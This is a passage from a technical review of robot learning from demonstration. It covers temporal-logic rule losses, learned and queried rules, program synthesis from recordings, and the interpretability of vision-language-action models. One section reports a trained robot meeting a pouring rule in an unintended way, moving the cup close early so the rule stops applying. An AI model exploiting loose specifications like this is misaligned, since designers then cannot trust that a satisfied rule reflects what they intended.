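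This also casts doubt on the 2020 paper's value of 0.0003 for avoiding an object. With γ = 0.005, the soft maximum as printed is already 0.0035 for two steps that satisfy the rule perfectly, and it grows with every further step, so the 0.0003 must have come from some other calculation. The drop from 0.0695 may still reflect a real improvement, but nobody can use the published formula to turn the final value into a guarantee.

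In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) also point out that the 2020 definitions do not account for the end of a movement. Standard linear temporal logic describes sequences that never end, but a robot's movement ends, and at the last step "next" has nothing to refer to. The newer version handles the end of a path explicitly and removes an inefficiency in the 2022 code, which could take hours for a complicated rule. Choosing γ remains difficult because a large value distorts the rule, zero leaves no usable gradient, and values very close to zero can make the computer's arithmetic unstable.

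### Obeying the rule in an unexpected way

A robot may satisfy a rule in a way that the rule's writer did not intend. In the pouring task, the added advice was not to tip the cup until it was close to the container. The written rule requires the cup to stay nearly upright whenever it is far from the container and at least as high as the container's recorded position. After training with the rule, the constraint loss fell from 0.0833 to 0.0038. The robot corrected an early wobble and delayed the final tip, but it also brought the cup close to the container earlier, so the rule stopped applying sooner and the robot was free to tip the cup.

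The solution here is harmless and arguably clever, but the formula is looser than the sentence. It treats the cup as close only when the squared distance is below 0.1, which means within about 32 cm if the positions are in metres. It also lets the robot tip the cup anywhere below the container's recorded height. Innes and Ramamoorthy report losses for this task but not how many rubber ducks landed outside the container, so the results don't show whether the looseness mattered.

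In a second PR2 task, the user demonstrated a reach towards a red cube and later added rules to avoid a purple bowl and visit a green cube. The constraint loss fell from 0.1143 to 0.0104, while the imitation loss rose from 0.0059 to 0.0710 because the robot had to leave the demonstrated path to follow the rules. This task is the clearest case for written rules, since no analysis of the demonstration could have recovered these two.

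### Checking the rule with the teacher

Written and learned rules can both be wrong. In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) give an example of why recordings alone are not enough. If a condition holds at all three steps of a recording, it may be meant to hold always, eventually or only for the first three steps. Their tool, Janaka, also takes an explanation in ordinary language. A language model proposes formulas, and if none fits the recordings well enough, a constraint solver builds a better one from parts of the proposed formulas. In 12 of 17 case studies, the combination produced better formulas than the language model alone.

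Faulty recordings can also make a method learn the wrong rule. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) altered recordings of an air-conditioning system whose true rule was that if the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four tests, their method learned that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied. They count this as a partial recovery, but a system that never switches on would satisfy the learned rule. Anyone who can read the formula can see the mistake, which would be hidden if the rule were stored in a neural network's weights.

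A more direct remedy is to ask the teacher about cases that some candidate rules allow and others forbid. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a delivery robot that must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point, the program's best guess requires only that a delivery come some time after each pickup. To test this guess, the program shows the teacher the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", which the guess allows and the true rule forbids. When the teacher rejects the sequence, the program discards the guess. In this example, the program needed 16 labelled sequences with a hint in words and 20 without one.

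Roy and Huang tested 36 target rules. When the program compared its guess with every remaining candidate, it always found a formula equivalent to the target, using on average fewer than seven labels beyond an initial ten. The same idea could strengthen the pasted-object test by showing the user scenes in which "avoid glasses" and "avoid shiny things" give different answers. This would check the person's rule instead of the network's.

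Learning from real people would be harder. Roy and Huang used a simulated teacher that labelled every sequence correctly, and they gave the program the relevant events and an upper limit on the formula's size. Wrong hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide what to compare first, but when it used detailed wrong hints to narrow the search, it found the right rule in only 58 of 100 runs.

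Innes and Ramamoorthy have to retrain the robot for each new rule, and their loss works best when progress is measurable. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) points out that a distance to a goal shrinks gradually but a light is either on or off, so a score for "the light is on" gives no guidance until the robot succeeds. The newer method in that paper learns individual behaviours and their effects from labelled demonstrations, and receives the temporal rule only when the robot is in use. Training on every possible instruction would be impractical, since ten behaviours allow 10,000 sequences of four. As with editing a learned program, the user can then change what the robot does without retraining it, as long as the demonstrations covered each behaviour the new rule needs.

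## Turning a demonstration into a program that an operator can edit

A rule limits what a robot may do, but many jobs also have an order, with steps that repeat. Burke and colleagues recover this order from a single recording and express it as a short program. In their main experiment, a PR2 reaches for four coloured blocks and a rubber duck in turn. Each time it gets to the duck, it goes back through the blocks in reverse. The researchers made the recording with a program they had written by hand, so they could compare the recovered program with the original.

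### From a recording to a string of goals

The method assumes that the arm is always heading for some goal pose, and that each joint moves faster the further it is from its goal. Engineers call this a proportional controller:

$$u = K(\theta_{\text{goal}} - \theta)$$

Here θ is the joint's current angle, *u* is its speed and *K* is a fixed number called the gain. With a gain of 0.5 per second, a joint 30 degrees short of its goal moves at 15 degrees per second, and a joint 10 degrees short moves at 5. A joint 30 degrees past its goal moves back at 15 degrees per second, so the same goal and gain describe an approach from either side.

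The recording contains angles and speeds, but not the goals, the gains or the moments when the arm switched from one goal to the next. To find them, the program keeps a set of 50 guesses, or particles, each consisting of a goal and a gain. At each time step it makes small changes to some guesses, in case the arm is still heading for the same goal, and replaces the others, in case the arm has switched. It then scores each guess by how well it predicts the recorded speeds, and draws the next set in proportion to the scores.

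An arm can take so many poses that random guesses would rarely be right, so the program draws new guesses from poses the arm reaches later in the recording. It favours those where the hand would be at an important place in the camera image. To find these places, Burke and colleagues trained a small end-to-end controller on 1,700 pairs of images and speeds, and calculated which pixels affected its output most. This controller can't do the task itself because it has no memory, and when the hand is at a block, nothing in its input shows whether the robot is on its way to the duck or on its way back. But the pixels with the largest effect on its output often belong to the objects the robot has to reach.

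The program finds the switches from the effective particle size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

where *w*ₖ is each guess's share of the total score. If all 50 guesses predict the movement equally well, the value is 50, and if one guess has the whole score, it is 1. Just after a switch, most guesses still point to the old goal and the value drops. In the middle of a movement, most of them agree and it peaks, so the program takes the best guess at each peak.

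Adding the image information raised the average effective particle size modestly, from 28.12 to 32.12, and widened the interquartile range from 7.60 to 12.45. The larger swings make the peaks easier to detect. Without the image information, the method failed to find sensible goals.

Grouping similar guesses left five controllers, one for each block and one for the duck. A common alternative, which uses linear equations to describe how the joint angles change from one moment to the next, needed 15 models for the same recording. Several of these models are needed to describe the movement towards one goal, and none contains a goal pose that an operator could inspect.

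### Reading and editing the result

The program then shortens the string of goals. It searches for repeated stretches and turns them into loops, and it turns there-and-back sequences of more than six steps into a list with a counter that runs up and then down. Whatever remains becomes a plain sequence. In ordinary words, the learned program is:

```
Repeat 6 times:
    visit 2, 1, 4, 0, 3, and go back through 0, 4, 1, 2
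    visit 3
Visit 2, 1, 4, 0, 3
```

Goal 3 is the duck. The hand-written program visits the goals in the same order but never stops. The six repetitions and the last half-round only reflect where the recording ended, and an operator who didn't know this could mistake them for part of the task.

The learned program turns back at the duck because the duck is last in the list, and the program reverses when its counter reaches the end. It has no rule about the duck itself. The hand-written program also reverses by position in a list, so the recovered program is faithful to its source. One recording could not have shown whether the rule was "turn back at the duck" or "turn back after the fifth goal", because the duck always came after the same four blocks. A second recording with the duck between two blocks would have distinguished the two rules.

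The difference matters when somebody edits the program or changes what is on the table. If an operator moves the duck to the middle of the list, the robot will pass it and turn back at a block. If somebody takes the duck away, a robot with a rule about ducks would have nothing to trigger the turn. This robot would still reach for wherever its perception network placed the missing duck, then turn back. An operator who adds a fifth block to the list changes both the outward and return journeys, but must also add it to the last line, or the final half-round will skip it.

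An operator can check which objects the robot will visit, in what order and how often, by reading the program and looking at the goal poses on the camera image. The robot relies on perception networks to find those objects in a new arrangement, and nobody can check these networks by reading them. Burke and colleagues trained them on 3,200 artificial images, made by cutting out the area around each goal and pasting it elsewhere. They tested the networks on 400 images of new arrangements and show the errors as box plots, but give no summary number or count of successful runs.

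When the researchers rearranged the blocks, the robot still visited them in the original order, whereas the end-to-end controller failed. But that controller had no memory and could not have done the task in any arrangement, so the comparison is weak evidence about end-to-end controllers with memory.

The method worked less well on a second task, in which the PR2 took down a tower of blocks and rebuilt it elsewhere. The method found a sensible cycle of four actions: position the gripper, close and raise it, position the block, then open and raise the gripper. But it defines a goal by the arm's joint angles, so placing a block at two heights counted as two actions. The resulting program was a sequence of 15 separate controllers with no loop. An operator could read it, but would have to add new goals by hand to build a taller tower.

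### Obstacles on a simulated oil rig

A program that uses important places in the image as candidate goals may mistake an obstacle for a goal, because an obstacle affects a controller's output as much as a target does. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Semi-supervised Learning From Demonstration Through Program Synthesis*, addressed this by also favouring candidate goals close to the path the robot took, which makes their program less likely to choose an obstacle. In their simulation, an operator drove a wheeled robot through four areas of an oil rig in a circuit and reversed direction on returning to the first.

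The method found the same order of visits (1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 4, 3, 2, 1) with and without obstacles. The earlier method of Burke and colleagues placed some goals off the path or on top of walls, and the robot could not complete a circuit.

The improvement came partly from better goals and partly from neural networks, which Smith and Ramamoorthy used in place of the proportional controllers. Each network covers one leg of the route and predicts where the robot should be over the next few seconds. Training the networks required about 11,000 data points from five demonstrations. One recording is still enough to produce the program, but not to train the networks that steer the robot around obstacles.

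The researchers then edited the program so that the robot goes from area 1 to area 3 and back, and leaves for area 4 if it has taken too long. No demonstration contained this sequence or the time limit. The simulated robot followed the new route, but it did not reach the time limit in the run they show. Even this short program could mislead a reader, because a comment beside the loop gives the number of repetitions as three, while the loop as printed, `range(1, 3)` in Python, runs only twice.

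Some edits that look reasonable also won't work. The network for a leg is reliable only in situations like those it trained on, and the operator can chain two legs only if a demonstration did so. Smith and Ramamoorthy warn that the behaviour is undefined outside these limits. They argue that reading a program takes less mental effort than watching a whole demonstration, but they did not test this with operators. The benefit also depends on the job. For a circuit in which the operator kept to the left side of the halls, the method found no pattern to shorten and produced a list of 17 steps.

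If reading the program doesn't answer a question, the operator can experiment on the networks. In one scene, a green barrier blocked the way and the network predicted a U-turn. When an operator erased the barrier from the image, the network predicted that the robot would drive on. The operator could conclude, without moving anything on the rig, that the barrier caused the predicted U-turn.

### Learning to see through a given program

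Sometimes the user already knows the program, but the robot has no way to get the program's inputs from a camera. For this case, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Learning Programmatically Structured Representations with Perceptor Gradients*, keep the program fixed and train only a network called the perceptor. The perceptor turns an image *s* into symbols σ, such as an object's position, and the program turns the symbols into an action. The system learns by trial and error from a reward, without demonstrations.

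Neural networks normally learn by working backwards through every calculation that led to the output, which is impossible if one of the steps is a route planner full of loops and conditions. Penkov and Ramamoorthy avoid this by having the perceptor draw its symbols at random from a distribution ψ. If τ is the record of one attempt and *w* stands for the network's weights, then

$$\nabla_w \log p(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_w \log \psi_w(\sigma_t \mid s_t)$$

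The program has no adjustable weights, so it drops out of the formula. Training makes the symbols that led to high rewards more likely. Any program works as long as it always returns an action.

In a test on balancing a pole on a moving cart, the program was a standard control formula. The system came close to the maximum reward after about 3,000 training rounds, compared with 7,000 for a network without the program, although the system's rewards varied more. On a five-by-five grid in a Minecraft-like world, the program was a route planner. The system came close to the best possible reward, about 11.35, in 2,000 rounds, while the ordinary network needed more than 30,000 to approach 10. The head start is unsurprising, since the planner already contains most of the solution. More usefully, the researchers could reuse the part that recognised the agent's position for a new task, collecting wood.

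The program names each symbol, but training makes the symbol match its name only as far as the task requires. In the balancing task, the four symbols were meant to stand for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The perceptor learned the position and angle well but neither speed, because the formula could balance the pole without them.

The formula constrains the symbols even less than this suggests. It pushes the cart left or right according to the sign of a weighted sum, with weights of 1 for position and 30.74 for angle. Adding 3.074 to the position and subtracting 0.1 from the angle leaves the sum unchanged, so the program pushes the cart the same way for both pairs of values. Penkov and Ramamoorthy needed one labelled episode to convert the learned numbers into actual positions and angles. An operator who relied on the names alone could therefore misread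 the network's output.

### End-to-end models now

When Burke and colleagues wrote in 2019, an end-to-end controller was typically a neural network trained for one task. The leading end-to-end systems are now vision-language-action models, which produce robot movements from camera images and an instruction in words. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to generate robot actions directly.

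These models have made much of the 2019 argument that end-to-end controllers are hard to adapt outdated. Li (2026) describes GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist, in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*. A person demonstrates a task once, in 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot attempts it with the objects in new positions, without retraining. Researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that another model, π0.7 from Physical Intelligence, folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms without ever having seen a folding demonstration on them.

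Developers now need to collect the data that users once had to provide. Generalist had collected more than 500,000 hours of it by April 2026, and the company describes a short demonstration as a reminder of something the model can almost do already.

Methods for inspecting robot models have not kept pace with the models themselves. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded the internal activity of several models during one task, then inserted it while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. With π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, the robot's movement followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. With two other models, it did so in between 50% and 60% of episodes.

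In tests on a real arm, they also moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. With the inserted activity, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, although it went to the object without that activity. The part of the network that produces movements seems to store coordinates rather than a concept of the object. The controllers of Burke and colleagues also start out as fixed poses, but an operator can see each pose, and a separate network adapts it to the new scene.

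Instructions in words are also less dependable than code for editing behaviour. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. They found that most of the models rely on the instruction mainly when the scene leaves the goal unclear. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found that π0.5 and a model from NVIDIA reacted strongly to swapping "left" and "right", but comparatively little to an instruction that named an absent object. Neither study covers π0.7 or GEN-1.5, which may follow instructions better.

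In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found internal directions related to how fast and which way a robot moves, and changed its behaviour by altering them, without retraining. The speed direction resembles the slow–fast axis in the Edinburgh sponge experiment, except that the researchers had to search for it after training instead of reserving a number for it beforehand. Häon and colleagues write that methods for inspecting and steering these models still fall far short of what engineers can do with classical robots.

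Other groups have continued to work on learning explicit structure. In *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) argue for combining neural networks with symbols, partly because end-to-end learning had achieved limited success in producing general-purpose robots. GEN-1.5 and π0.7 weaken that premise. But Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu's proposal also addresses a gap in the 2019 programs by giving each action one condition that must hold before it starts and another that must hold when it ends. If "visit goal 3" ended with the condition "the hand is at the duck", the robot could check that condition and detect that the duck was missing.

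*Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) describes a program that learns such conditions from demonstrations. The program groups relative positions that recur between objects in the recordings, such as one block resting on another, and treats each group as a possible relation. It then selects relations that divide the task into many short steps while requiring few kinds of action. Because "on top of" depends on the blocks' relative positions, it can treat placing a block on a tower as the same action at any height, which the 2019 tower program could not do.

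A standard planner combines the learned actions to reach new goals. With 300 demonstrations, the method had high success rates in three simulated tasks, even with more objects than in training. A version that replaced the planner with a neural network failed on new goals and on larger numbers of objects. The relations have no names, so the researchers named each one by looking at overlaid pictures of the scenes in which it held. The plans became readable only after a person had interpreted the symbols. The method also receives the objects' types and positions directly, whereas vision-language-action models work from camera images. Keller and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real robot.
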